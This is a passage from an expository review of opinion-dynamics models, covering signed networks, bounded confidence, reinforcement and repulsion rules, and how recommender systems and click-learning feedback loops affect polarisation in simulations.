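People can also differ in how stubborn they are. In *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024), only some people are stubborn, and a fully stubborn person is equivalent to someone who listens to nobody. Such a person can decide where both camps end up. If C stays at 0.1 in the balanced triangle and the others aren't stubborn, A and B move from 0.6 and 0.2 to −0.1.

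Another approach is to measure how close a network is to balance. Vendeville and Diaz-Diaz (2024), in *Modelling echo chamber effects in signed networks*, subtracted the share of unbalanced triangles from the share of balanced ones. If each link in a perfectly balanced network changes its sign with probability η, this measure falls from 1 to about (1 − 2η)³. Changing a tenth of the links reduces it to 0.51, so about 76% of triangles are still balanced.

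Simulations have followed a piece of news that people can frame in two opposite ways. People keep the framing they receive from a friend and reverse the framing they receive from a foe. In networks that were more balanced than not, the correlation between framing and group membership rose steadily with the degree of balance. If everyone is linked to everyone else and always passes the news on, the correlation is 1 − 2η, where η is the share of links that are hostile within a group or friendly between groups. The correlation is therefore 0.8 when a tenth of the links are of this kind. So opposed camps don't always require perfect balance, although this model concerns the framing of news rather than gradual changes of opinion.

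Vendeville and Diaz-Diaz also found echo chambers in some networks where people were mostly hostile to their own group and friendly to the other. In the basic version of the model, these echo chambers disappeared when people no longer all acted at the same moment, so they were probably an artefact of that timing.

*Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* (Thota, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) models two groups set in advance, with friendly and hostile links both within and between them. The model includes a fading memory of past disagreement, which prevents opinions from all going to 0 or growing without limit. In a simulation with groups of 45 and 35 people, all links within groups were friendly. When 10% of the links between groups were hostile, everyone agreed. At 50%, opinions formed several clusters, and at 90% they formed two opposed camps.

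Thota and colleagues also used a network of US senators from 2015 to 2017. A link was friendly if two senators co-sponsored bills together more often than chance would predict, and hostile if they did so less often. Only 18 of the 2,113 links between the parties were friendly, but because of exceptions like these, Altafini's rule would almost certainly move every senator's opinion to 0. Their own model produced two opposed camps when the links that fitted the party divide had five times the weight of the exceptions, and several clusters when all links had equal weight. To obtain consensus, they had to make 79 of the hostile links friendly and give friendly links 60 times the weight of hostile ones. They chose these weights themselves and also changed the memory setting between the two-camp and several-cluster cases, so the results show what the model can produce but are not evidence of how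 senators' opinions moved.

### Thresholds for friends and foes

Liu, Mäs and colleagues (2023), in *When Intuition Fails*, brought signed links and bounded confidence together. Friends attract each other only if their opinions differ by no more than a trust threshold, which is the confidence threshold applied to friends alone. Foes repel each other only if their opinions differ by at least a repulsion threshold. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and everyone updates at once:

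xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + 0.5 [ (p/N)(X⁺ − xᵢ(t)) + (q/N)(xᵢ(t) − X⁻) ]

N is the number of people i has links to, p is the number of friends close enough to attract i, and X⁺ is their average opinion. q is the number of foes far enough away to repel i, and X⁻ is their average opinion.

The links, which Liu and colleagues intend to represent affective polarisation, never change. The model can therefore show how dislike affects opinions, but not how it grows.

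Their main example is a ring of ten people, A to J, each with two neighbours. A and J are foes, and the other nine links are friendly. A to E start at or below 0.5 and F to J start above it. The repulsion threshold is 0.5, and the outcome depends on the trust threshold:

- **At 0.15, there are three clusters.** B to E agree among themselves, and so do F to J. E and F are friends but too far apart to influence each other. A is too far from B to be attracted and too close to J to be repelled, so A stays put.
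- **At 0.3, the ring bipolarises.** A is now open to B's influence and joins that group. This takes A more than 0.5 away from J, so the two foes begin to repel each other. Each moves towards an end of the scale and pulls their friends along.
- **At 0.5, everyone agrees.** E and F influence each other from the start and bring the two halves together, so A and J never get far enough apart to repel each other.

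Small movements can trigger the split at 0.3. Suppose A is at 0.35, B and C are at 0.15, and H, I and J are at 0.82. A and J are 0.47 apart, so neither affects the other at first. B pulls A to 0.30 in one step, which widens the gap to 0.52. One step later, A is at 0.145 and J is at 0.95.

Balance theory explains all three outcomes if we count only active links. The full ring is unbalanced because its only loop has one hostile link. At a trust threshold of 0.3, the friendship between E and F is inactive. The remaining links form a chain, which is always balanced, and its two camps are A to E and F to J. At 0.5, the hostile link is inactive instead, so only friendships remain. At 0.15, the inactive links cut the ring into three pieces.

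The thresholds can therefore make an unbalanced network behave like a balanced one. Once everyone is at one end of the scale or the other, nobody moves, whatever the signs of the links, because friends in opposite camps are too far apart to attract each other and foes in the same camp are too close to repel each other.

Adding friendships has a similarly uneven effect. Liu and colleagues kept the trust threshold at 0.3 and gave each person friendly links to more of the people nearby. With four links each instead of two, the ring reached consensus because A connected the two halves. With six, it split again because each half reached internal agreement so quickly that it drew in the people who could have connected it to the other half.

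Liu and colleagues had designed the starting opinions to produce these effects, so they repeated the simulations with random ones, drawing those of A to E from the lower half of the scale and those of F to J from the upper half. With a trust threshold of 0.15, bipolarisation was usually low. At 0.3, 45% of 500 runs ended in perfect bipolarisation and fewer than 5% in consensus. At 0.5, about 35% of runs ended in consensus and 30% in perfect bipolarisation. In roughly another 30%, A and J went to opposite ends and the other eight people spread out evenly between them. All ten links are active in that final state, so the ring really is unbalanced.

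Average bipolarisation therefore rose and then fell, as in the designed example. But in half of all random draws, A and J start more than 0.5 apart and repel each other immediately, without B first pulling A away. The 45% therefore overstates how often attraction between friends sets off the repulsion.

A larger test used 100 people with an average of six links each, mostly to near neighbours. Hostile links, placed at random, made up 6.7% of the total. With a repulsion threshold of 0.5 and a trust threshold of 0.1, all 500 runs ended in several moderate clusters. At a trust threshold of 0.3, 15% of runs ended in perfect bipolarisation, but about a third ended in consensus. At 0.5, most ended in consensus or with little difference of opinion. Greater openness among friends can therefore still produce opposed camps in a larger, less regular network, but in this test it led to agreement more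 often.

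## Does showing people like-minded others increase polarisation in the models?

In the models described so far, people mostly meet at random or through fixed links. A recommender that favours similar opinions and does not learn from clicks changes whom people meet but not how they respond. Depending on the influence rule, this recommender can split a population, only delay agreement, or prevent a split.

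### A bias towards similar partners

Sîrbu and colleagues added such a filter to Deffuant's bounded-confidence model. The simulation picks a person i at random and then picks a partner j with this probability:

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ), summed over everyone except i

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two opinions and γ is the strength of the bias. At γ = 0, partners are chosen at random, as in the original model. At γ = 1, someone 0.05 away is six times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.3 away, and at γ = 1.6 about 18 times as likely.

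The effect on a whole population is large. If 500 opinions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and there is no bias, a person in the middle has 80% of their encounters with people whose opinions are more than 0.1 from their own. That share falls to 26% at γ = 1 and 4% at γ = 1.6.

The influence rule is unchanged, so two people whose opinions are within ε of each other both adopt the midpoint. Sîrbu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 500 people at each setting and averaged the effective number of clusters.

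- At ε = 0.35, the unbiased model gives one cluster. Additional clusters begin to appear at γ = 1.3.
- At ε = 0.32, consensus begins to break before γ reaches 1, and the average is close to two clusters at γ = 1.6.
- At ε = 0.2, the unbiased model already gives two clusters, and the bias moves the average towards three.
- Above ε = 0.4, there was always one cluster.

The likely reason is that people with similar opinions converge before they have met many others. This leaves nobody with intermediate opinions to bring the groups within range of each other. Near the transition, the outcome depends on chance. At ε = 0.32 and γ = 1.1, two clusters coexisted for a while and then merged in some runs, but never merged in others.

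The filter can't make a split permanent without the confidence threshold, because every pair has some chance of meeting. When Sîrbu and colleagues set the threshold, ε, to 1, so that everyone could influence everyone, the population always reached consensus eventually.

But the filter can greatly delay a stable state. At ε = 0.4, the number of encounters needed to reach one grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4), or about 2.7 times as many at γ = 1 as without bias and about 50 times as many at γ = 1.5. This is because an encounter reduces total disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two people's opinions, and the filter mostly pairs people who hardly differ. Sîrbu and colleagues argue that a real population might never reach a consensus that takes this long, and expect the same delay in many other models where encounters only draw opinions together.

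The length of the delay partly reflects a programming choice. The formula would divide by zero if two people agreed exactly, so the simulation treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, everyone within each group agrees exactly, and the groups' opinions are 0.3 apart. At γ = 1.6, a member of one group meets someone from the other about once in 366,000 encounters. With a minimum distance of 0.001, it would be about once in 9,000.

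Sîrbu and colleagues also report that the bias increases polarisation, which they measure as the average distance between pairs of people. On average, people end up further apart than they would without the bias, but not further apart than they started, because the total distance between people can only fall in this model. For example, evenly spread opinions have an average distance of 0.33, while two equal clusters at 0.25 and 0.75 have an average distance of 0.25.

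In these simulations of 100 to 1,000 people, small populations split more easily than large ones. A gap in the middle of the starting opinions also made consensus harder, and the filter added to this effect. However, Sîrbu and colleagues mention a study by Gargiulo and Gandica in which homophily helped Deffuant's model reach consensus. They suggest that the difference may come from rare encounters between people with distant opinions, which their own filter still allows but a strongly homophilous network might not.

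### The network underneath

Sîrbu and colleagues ran their main simulations with populations in which anyone could meet anyone. They also tried networks in which a few people have very many links, and found the same behaviour as long as links were plentiful. With very few links, the number of clusters rose.

In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) found that filtering could make polarisation worse, but that the organisation of social ties was a key factor, even when the competing opinions started out equally common. According to the summary in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, echo chambers formed more easily in networks where a person's contacts also know one another and few shortcuts join distant parts. People in such a network hear the locally common opinion repeatedly,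 from several contacts. Close-knit groups that share an opinion are less likely to form when contacts are more random.

Keijzer and Mäs describe simulations of Axelrod's model of cultural change in which sending a message to all of one's contacts at once, as people do on social media, produced more fragmentation than communicating with them one at a time. Most opinion models still use one-to-one encounters because their designers had offline conversation in mind.

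### When agreement makes people more extreme

In a reinforcement model, such as the exchange of arguments mentioned earlier, contact with someone on the same side makes a person more extreme. Suppose two people each know two arguments for a policy and one against it. If each learns a new supporting argument from the other, the supporting share of the arguments they know rises from 67% to 75%. If one of them instead learns a new opposing argument from an opponent, that person's share falls to 50%. A filter that arranges more conversations between like-minded people therefore makes both sides more extreme, and Mäs and Flache showed that this can produce bipolarisation without anybody wanting to be different from others.

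Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, built a reinforcement model without explicit arguments. An opinion can be any number. Its sign gives the side a person is on, and its size gives the strength of their conviction. Opinions change continuously:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(αxⱼ)

The term −xᵢ makes people drift back to neutral when nobody talks to them about the issue. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 if i is hearing from j at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so a contact always pushes i towards the contact's own side, but there is a limit to how hard even an extremist can push. Baumann and colleagues call α the controversialness of the issue. When α is high, even people with mild views have a strong influence.

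Suppose K and α are both 3 and two people with opinions of 0.2 constantly hear each other. They push each other upwards until both are at 3. If one starts at 0.2 and the other at −0.2, both go to 0. If α is 0.3 instead, even the like-minded pair drifts to 0, because the mutual push is too weak to make up for the loss of interest.

Now replace the two people with two equal camps, at 0.2 and −0.2, and give everyone a fixed share of contact with their own side. (This is a simplification of the model, with the total amount of contact held constant.)

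- With 90% of contact inside the camp, the camps settle at 2.4 and −2.4.
- With 70%, they settle at 1.2 and −1.2.
- With 50%, the two sides' influence cancels out and everyone goes to 0, but only if the balance is perfect. With the slightest tilt, everyone moves to the same side and ends at 3.

In this example, the filter keeps two opposed camps in existence, but it doesn't cause their extremism. Without the filter, people become even more extreme, but all in the same direction. The bipolarisation index used earlier would be much higher with the filter, because unanimous extremism scores 0.

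The example also has a tipping point. Two camps can last only if people have more than about 60% of their contact with their own side. Moving from 59% to 62% would change the long-run outcome from one camp to two, whereas moving from 70% to 73% would only push the existing camps a little further apart. Keijzer and Mäs had this kind of jump in mind when they warned that a small amount of personalisation could have a large effect.

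The full simulation behaves similarly. Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose opinions started evenly spread between −1 and 1. Most people were rarely active, and a few were often active. An active person contacted ten others, chosen with Sîrbu and colleagues' distance formula, whose exponent is here called β. When the issue was uncontroversial (α = 0.05), everyone became neutral even with a fairly strong bias of β = 2. At α = 3, random contact took everyone to one side, while β = 3 produced two camps on opposite sides, well outside the starting range.

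Baumann and colleagues also derived the level of controversialness above which opinions shift from neutral to extreme when contact is random. This threshold falls as influence becomes stronger, people become more active or contacts become more mutual. With the settings above, it is about 0.54. The formula assumes no homophily, so a controversial issue can radicalise people in this model without any filter.

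With moderate homophily, one of the two camps eventually absorbs the other. The time this takes grows at least exponentially with the homophily parameter β, and above some value of β, Baumann and colleagues could not run the simulation long enough to see this happen.

They compared the model with Twitter debates on gun control, abortion and Obamacare. In the data, more active users held more extreme positions, and users mostly followed people with positions like their own. The model reproduces both patterns. This is weak evidence about recommenders because β combines users' own preference for similar people with anything the platform adds, so the same β would fit whichever was responsible.

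### When opponents repel each other

In what Keijzer and Mäs call "rejection models", people move away from very distant opinions and usually average their own with those that are fairly close. Under personalisation, even the most extreme people mainly meet others who are slightly less extreme, which gradually moderates their opinions. Without personalisation, they regularly meet opponents and move further away from them.

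Mäs and Bischofberger compared the two kinds of model in 2015 and found that personalisation increases polarisation under reinforcement but reduces it under rejection. Keijzer and Mäs illustrate this with four simulation runs, one with and one without personalisation for each rule.

The simulation in *Polarization on Social Media* covers the ground between these cases by varying the filter and the influence rule together. Its formula for influence can be written as follows:

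xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + a(1 − d/R)(xⱼ − xᵢ(t))

Here d is the distance between the two opinions, a is the persuasiveness of the message, and R is the repulsion threshold. An opinion that would move past either end of the scale stops at 0 or 1.

With a = 0.5 and R = 0.5, a message from someone at 0.5 moves a person at 0.3 to 0.36. A message from someone at 0.8 has no effect, because the distance is exactly R, and one from someone at 0.9 moves the person away, to 0.24. Attraction is strongest at half the repulsion threshold, here a distance of 0.25, because closer opinions leave less room to move and more distant ones are less persuasive.

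The sender is chosen at random from the receiver's bubble, the group of people closest to the receiver in opinion. The simulation has 50 people with random starting opinions, and its 320 runs use different bubble sizes and repulsion thresholds.

If opinions start evenly spread, a bubble containing 80% of the population extends about 0.8 along the scale for someone at one end, but only about 0.4 in each direction for someone in the middle. If R is 0.5, about three in eight messages repel the person at the end and none repel the person in the middle. A bubble containing 20% extends at most 0.2, so no messages repel anyone at first.

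With large bubbles of about 80%, a high repulsion threshold led to consensus, even among people who hadn't always been in each other's bubbles. As the threshold fell, the population passed quickly through a phase of varied opinions, then split into two camps at opposite ends of the scale. With small bubbles, the threshold made little difference over most of its range. People agreed with those in their own bubble, and the resulting groups stayed fairly close in opinion.

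Small bubbles didn't fully prevent polarisation. A bubble always contains the same number of people, so it can include outsiders when a group of like-minded people is too small to fill it. Encounters between groups were rare, but they pushed the groups apart when people were quick to take offence. At the lowest thresholds, the population still ended up in two camps at the poles.

The simulation therefore supports both popular claims about filter bubbles, but under different conditions. Removing the filter helps a tolerant population agree and can polarise an intolerant one. These runs used assumed thresholds, which the same researchers later replaced with estimates from an experiment.

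### Recommending new contacts

A platform can also change the network itself by suggesting accounts to follow. These suggestions are often based on mutual friends and need no information about opinions. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) found that such suggestions can be enough to polarise a model population, even if nobody in it wants to avoid disagreement. Suggestions based on mutual friends create tightly knit groups, and different opinions can then persist in different groups.

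Recommending people by mutual friends can mix two camps even when most links are within them. Suppose the camps are equal in size and 80% of everyone's links are to their own camp. The number of mutual friends two people have is proportional to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 if they are in the same camp, and to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if they aren't. A recommender that picks people in proportion to mutual friends therefore suggests someone from the user's own camp 68% of the time. This is less than the existing 80%, so following its suggestions would reduce the share of links within each camp.

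A recommender that favours the top of the ranking does the opposite. If it picks people in proportion to the cube of the number of mutual friends, 91% of its suggestions come from the user's own camp. But if only 60% of links were within camps to begin with, that share would be only 56%. The same recommender can therefore separate the camps in one network and mix them in another.

Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, found a similar dependence in much more detailed simulations. Their networks had 400 people and about 5,500 links. They varied how separate the communities were and how likely people were to share their community's opinion, and ran 500 simulations with each recommender. Three used only the network, and a fourth matched people by opinion. Users who accepted a suggestion dropped one of their existing links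 at random.

Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of those they follow. All the recommenders raised this correlation when most people shared their community's opinion but many links still connected the communities. When people's opinions had little to do with their community, the effect was very small and sometimes negative. Networks that were already divided could not be separated much further, and two of the recommenders that could reach distant parts of the network mixed the communities instead. These patterns held under bounded confidence and under a very different influence rule, in which people share experimental results about a question with a true answer.

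The recommenders alone often had small effects. Personalised PageRank recommends people whom a random walk from the user often reaches. Under bounded confidence, in a network favourable to echo chambers, it raised the correlation by 0.08 when users dropped links at random. When users instead dropped links to people they disagreed with, the correlation rose by 0.76. With the same selective unfollowing, it rose by 0.64 in a network where the recommender alone had slightly lowered it. Both of these larger increases are measured against a network that never changed, so they combine the effects of recommendations and unfollowing, but most of the increase clearly comes from the unfollowing.

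Cinus and colleagues also measured how hard it is to cross from one side of the issue to the other by following links at random. Personalised PageRank made crossing harder in most networks. A recommender based on overlap between people's immediate contacts generally made it slightly easier, although it had increased the local correlation in some of the same conditions. So one recommender can surround people with more agreement while leaving the two sides slightly better connected.

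Both measures describe where opinions are located in the network, not how extreme they are. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, found more evidence about exposure and clustering than about changes in attitudes or ideology.

Some simulations compare recommender systems with a baseline without recommendations. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes one in which users with strong biased assimilation polarised less under every recommender than with fixed links. The recommenders often introduced users to more varied contacts. Without biased assimilation, some recommenders reduced polarisation and others increased it slightly.

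### Similar opinions or mutual friends?

Real recommender systems combine information about users' interests with information about their network. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) modelled this combination in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. At each step, every user gains one recommended link and loses a random old one. One parameter sets the relative weight of similar opinions and mutual friends in the recommendation, and two exponents set how strongly it favours the most similar candidates. Opinions follow a step-by-step version of Baumann and colleagues' reinforcement rule.

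They chose settings under which random links lead to agreement, so any lasting division must come from the recommender. With these settings, opinions can't go beyond 10 in either direction, and a unanimous population settles close to that extreme, at about 9.95.

The population split when the recommender favoured either similar opinions or mutual friends strongly enough. With similar opinions, the split occurred once the exponent reached about 1 and usually produced two separate groups of roughly equal size. With mutual friends, the exponent had to be above 1, as the calculation with the two camps would suggest, and the network broke into one large group and many small ones. Polarisation, measured as the spread of opinions, was lower with mutual friends because most people were on the same side.

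Opinions ended up most moderate when the recommender strongly favoured similar opinions and weakly favoured mutual friends. The weak preference for mutual friends kept the two camps connected, so people heard enough from the other side to offset some of the reinforcement from their own. Giving more weight to mutual friends let one side take over, while giving more weight to similar opinions separated the camps and made them more extreme. This result depends on the model's assumption that opponents always moderate each other. Dantas Franco and colleagues suggest testing it with bounded confidence and with people who oppose their contacts. An obvious way it could fail is if opponents pushed each other further apart.

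Santos and colleagues considered mixed populations, in which some people converge with opponents and others move away from them. They found that linking people with few contacts in common still moderated opinions. At least in their model, some repulsion is therefore not enough to make cross-cutting links harmful.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) used a voter model, in which each person holds one of a few fixed opinions and copies their contacts. In one version, users could link to anyone who shared their opinion. In the other, they found new links through friends of friends. The friend-of-a-friend version broke the network into many small components, while the opinion-matching version tended to produce two, which agrees with the results on mutual friends above. But the friend-of-a-friend version also produced more polarisation, whereas Dantas Franco and colleagues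 found more with opinion matching. The two models differ in their influence rules and in how users find new contacts, so neither result settles which kind of recommender is worse.

### Whether the network or opinions divide first

Two populations can reach the same divided state in different ways. Zhao and colleagues studied the order of events in a model with separate parts for the recommender, influence and unfollowing. In some runs, opinions formed clusters while people still followed others from all sides, and in others, people sorted themselves into like-minded networks while opinions were still spread out.

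Whether opinions or the network divided first depended mainly on how fast people changed their minds compared with how fast they changed their contacts. Both orders occurred without personalisation in an example with random recommendations, where users had a 2.5% chance per step of replacing a contact they disagreed with. Opinions divided first when users' opinions moved 5% of the way towards agreeable posts at each step, and the network divided first when they moved only 0.5% of the way.

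Zhao and colleagues then ran 1,024 combinations of settings 36 times each. When opinions and contacts changed at similar speeds, recommending posts with similar opinions made the network more likely to divide before opinions did. Recommending accounts with many shared connections more often led opinions to divide first. But in some populations where influence was much faster than unfollowing, recommending posts with similar opinions had the reverse effect.

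An early split in the network doesn't necessarily lead to lasting disagreement. When users wrote only original posts, runs with an early split almost always ended in consensus. With reposting, a substantial share ended in separate camps. Zhao and colleagues argue that reposts trap slow-moving groups in local agreement and make small differences matter, even though they carry posts beyond the author's own followers. Reposts also gave users more reasons to unfollow, because a like-minded account could pass on a post they disliked.

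In populations that reached consensus, matching users by opinion often reduced the temporary polarisation beforehand. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that such recommenders produce more intense echo chambers. Their evidence includes the number of closed triads, in which one user follows two others and one of those follows the other. When the network divided first, opinion matching produced only 7% more closed triads than recommendations based on shared connections.

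These results all assume bounded confidence, so "polarisation" again means clustering within the original range of opinions. In summary, the models in which people encounter others mainly because their opinions are similar predict the following.

| Influence rule | Predicted effect of personalisation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging with anyone | Slower consensus, but the same final state | Sîrbu and colleagues, with ε = 1 |
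| Bounded confidence | More clusters, but no new extremes | Sîrbu and colleagues, with smaller ε |
| Reinforcement | Two extreme camps where random contact would take everyone to one side | Baumann and colleagues, on a controversial issue |
| Attraction nearby, repulsion at a distance | Less bipolarisation if it hides repellent opinions; little protection if small differences already repel | *Polarization on Social Media*, before calibration |

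## What changes when the recommender learns from clicks?

Most of the recommenders in the previous section compared people's opinions or counted their mutual friends. A recommender that learns only from clicks can estimate a user's opinion incorrectly, and because its recommendations also influence the user, they can shift the user's opinion to match the estimate.

### One user and one recommender

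Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced this feedback loop to one user, one issue and a news aggregator. Every article is either for a policy (+1) or against it (−1), and the user's opinion o lies somewhere between. The user sees one article at each step and updates as follows:

o(t+1) = αo₀ + βo(t) + γp(t)

Here p(t) is the article's position and o₀ is the user's initial leaning, which influences their opinion at every step. The three weights are positive and add up to 1. The update rule combines assimilation with stubbornness, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

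The chance that the user clicks on the article is (1 + o × p)/2. Someone at 0.3 clicks on 65% of the articles in favour and 35% of those against, while someone at 0 clicks on half of each. The recommender doesn't know o or this formula. It works like this:

1. It shows one article from each side, in random order.
2. For each side, it keeps track of the share of articles the user has clicked on.
3. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − q, and the other side with probability q.

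The recommender exploits what it has learned by showing the more successful side, and explores by showing the other side in case the user now prefers it. Recommendations are random when q = 0.5, and most of the simulations used q = 0.05.

The headline influences the user whether or not they click on it. Rossi and colleagues designed the model this way so that the user would absorb both sides equally readily and be biased only in what they click. Any lopsidedness that recommendations add to the user's opinion then comes from how the recommender responds to those clicks.

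In the simulations, the recommender usually settled on one side. If it favours articles for the policy, their average position is 1 − 2q. Putting that in place of p(t) and looking for the opinion that no longer changes gives the first of these long-run averages, and the second follows in the same way:

- Mostly articles for the policy: (αo₀ + γ(1 − 2q)) / (α + γ)
- Mostly articles against it: (αo₀ − γ(1 − 2q)) / (α + γ)

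The table applies this to a user whose initial leaning is 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15.

| q | Mostly for: opinion and click rate | Mostly against: opinion and click rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.60, 77% | −0.30, 63.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.40, 60% | −0.10, 52.5% |
| 0.5 (random) | 0.15, 50% | 0.15, 50% |

The same user can end up on either side, depending on a few early clicks. Suppose the recommender settles on articles against the policy, and the user's opinion drifts to −0.30. The user then clicks on 65% of those articles and 35% of articles for the policy, so the click record supports the recommender's choice. Showing mostly articles for the policy would eventually have produced more clicks, but the recommender can't learn this by showing one occasionally, because it would take many to move the user back.

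A strong enough prior leaning prevents such a mistake. Both outcomes are possible only if the leaning, in either direction, is weaker than γ(1 − 2q)/α. This limit is 0.9 in the example with q = 0.05, but 0.45 if α is 0.2 and γ is 0.1. Rossi and colleagues used those last values to run 1,000 simulations at each of 21 starting points, and the results matched the prediction very well.

Most simulated users became more extreme than they were at the start. According to the formula, this happens to anyone on the favoured side whose initial leaning is milder than 1 − 2q, the average position of the feed. At q = 0.05, the threshold is 0.9.

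The recommender also gets more clicks from users with more extreme opinions. When q = 0.05 and the feed mostly agrees with the user, a user with opinion 0.2 clicks on 59% of articles and one with opinion 0.9 clicks on 90.5%. Moving a user towards an extreme therefore increases clicks, even though the recommender's objective doesn't include opinions.

More exploration weakens this effect but loses the platform many of its extra clicks. For a user with no initial leaning, exploring enough to halve 1 − 2q halves the shift in opinion but cuts the extra clicks to a quarter.

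These results depend on which articles the aggregator can recommend. Every article is at one end of the scale, so moderate users don't reliably click on any of them.

### Changes that a survey can miss

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, applied the same influence rule to a large population and let content take any position. The platform observes users only through a reward, such as viewing time, which falls as the distance between the user's opinion and the content grows. It shows each user the position that has earned the highest reward from them so far, but tries a random one at regular intervals.

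In the simplest case, the recommender picks one random position for each person at the start and shows them only that position from then on. Suppose half the population is at 1 and half at −1, the random content is split the same way, and people have no lasting attachment to their initial opinions. Half of each camp then receives the other camp's content and changes sides. A poll would show an even split before and after, although half the population had reversed its view.

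When people remain attached to their initial opinions, changes in individual opinions are partly visible in the population as a whole. Suppose that opinions and content have the same bell-shaped distribution and that people's final opinions give a weight of one third to their initial ones. The typical (root-mean-square) change in a person's opinion is then 0.94 standard deviations of the initial distribution. The population's average stays the same and its standard deviation shrinks by a quarter, so a poll would show some change, but much less than individuals had undergone.

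The recommender in this case learns nothing because it never acts on the reward. But Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simulations with regular exploration. When people had little or no attachment to their initial opinions, the settings that moved individuals most tended to move the overall distribution least, though this pattern faded as attachment grew.

Surveys that question new people each time, such as exit polls, can compare only distributions of opinion, so an unchanged result is weak evidence that a feed has no influence. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who had a different feed, since people change their minds for many other reasons. The population in the polling example is no more polarised than at the start, however, so a feed can have a large influence without increasing polarisation.

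Frequent exploration can produce moderate opinions even when the content is polarised. In one simulation, the content clustered around −1 and 1, the platform explored every third step, and users had no attachment to their initial opinions. Their final opinions roughly followed a single bell curve, because each user received content from both clusters and averaged it.

### Learning from other people's clicks

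Real recommenders also use other people's behaviour. In collaborative filtering, a system recommends to one user what users with similar histories have chosen. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, studied a population that always follows such recommendations. When it is user u's turn, the probability of clicking on item i is:

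P(u clicks i) = Σᵥ (sᵤᵥ^A / Σₖ sᵤₖ^A) × (rᵥᵢ^B / Σⱼ rᵥⱼ^B)

Here rᵥᵢ is the number of times user v has clicked on item i. The similarity sᵤᵥ is 1 if u and v split their clicks among the items in the same proportions, and 0 if they have clicked on none of the same items. The first fraction sets how much v's history counts for u, and the second turns that history into a recommendation. The sum includes u's own history.

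The exponent B is the popularity bias. Suppose someone has clicked on three items 6, 3 and 1 times. At B = 1, the recommender shows them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. At B = 2, the shares are 78%, 20% and 2%, so the first item's lead grows with every round. At B = 0.5, they are 47%, 33% and 19%, and its lead shrinks.

The exponent A is the similarity bias. If one user's history has a similarity of 0.8 to u's and another's has 0.2, the first counts four times as much at A = 1 and sixteen times as much at A = 2.

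In large populations with many items, there are three possible long-run outcomes:

- **Disorder, when B is below 1.** Everyone clicks on everything equally often.
- **Consensus, when B is above 1 and A is below 1.** Everyone clicks on the same item.
- **Polarisation, when both are above 1.** Each user sticks to one item, but different groups stick to different items.

The value of A can determine whether groups stay separate. Suppose two equal groups each give 99% of their clicks to their own item and 1% to the other group's, so the similarity between members of different groups is about 0.02. Suppose also that B is so high that each history recommends only its most-clicked item. At A = 2, people then click on the other group's item 0.04% of the time, down from 1%, and the groups grow further apart. At A = 0.5, they click on it 12% of the time, and the separation breaks down.

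Consensus remains possible but becomes very unlikely when both exponents are above 1. If A is so large that people follow only their own histories, ten users choosing between two items all settle on the same one in 1 run in 512.

The users in Bellina and colleagues' model have no opinions or tastes, and they all start out identical. Chance makes some click histories slightly more alike than others, and the algorithm amplifies the resemblance. Unlike the models with similarity filters in the previous section, this one has no built-in homophily based on opinions. If people's clicks on a real platform reflect their politics, the same process could sort them politically even if the system has no data on their political views.

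The model's outcome, though, is closer to fragmentation than to bipolarisation. Its items have no positions on a scale, so two groups attached to different items could be far apart or almost in agreement.

The standard form of collaborative filtering has A = B = 1, on the boundary between these outcomes. On the line B = 1, users develop favourites but continue to choose other items. If people follow only their own histories, the process is like drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect on the mix, but no colour has to take over. Bellina and colleagues regard this boundary as the best place to operate because recommendations there are both personal and varied.

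Moving B slightly away from the boundary at 1 might not matter much in practice. When people follow only their own histories, the equations imply that a small departure from an even mix grows in proportion to t^(B−1), where t is the length of the history. At B = 1.1, the departure doubles only when the history becomes about a thousand times longer.

Bellina and colleagues compared the model with listening records from the music site Last.fm, using up to 5,000 users and the 1,000 most popular artists. They fixed B at 1 because listening was spread very unevenly across artists, and found that values of A between 1.7 and 2 fit best. The model reproduced some patterns but not the full range of artists' popularity. We can't infer from the fit how strongly the site's algorithm influenced anyone, because fans who share a taste in music would also have similar histories.

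### Starting opinions, available content and viral items

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, modelled a short-video feed whose recommender combines each user's history with overall popularity. Each of 500 users can like a video, dislike it or do neither, and watches more of it if it takes their side, especially if both the user and the video are extreme. The longer they watch, the further their opinion moves towards the video's position. The recommender scores each available position using the user's past likes and viewing time, and that position's share of all users' recent likes. A setting controls how strongly it favours high-scoring positions.

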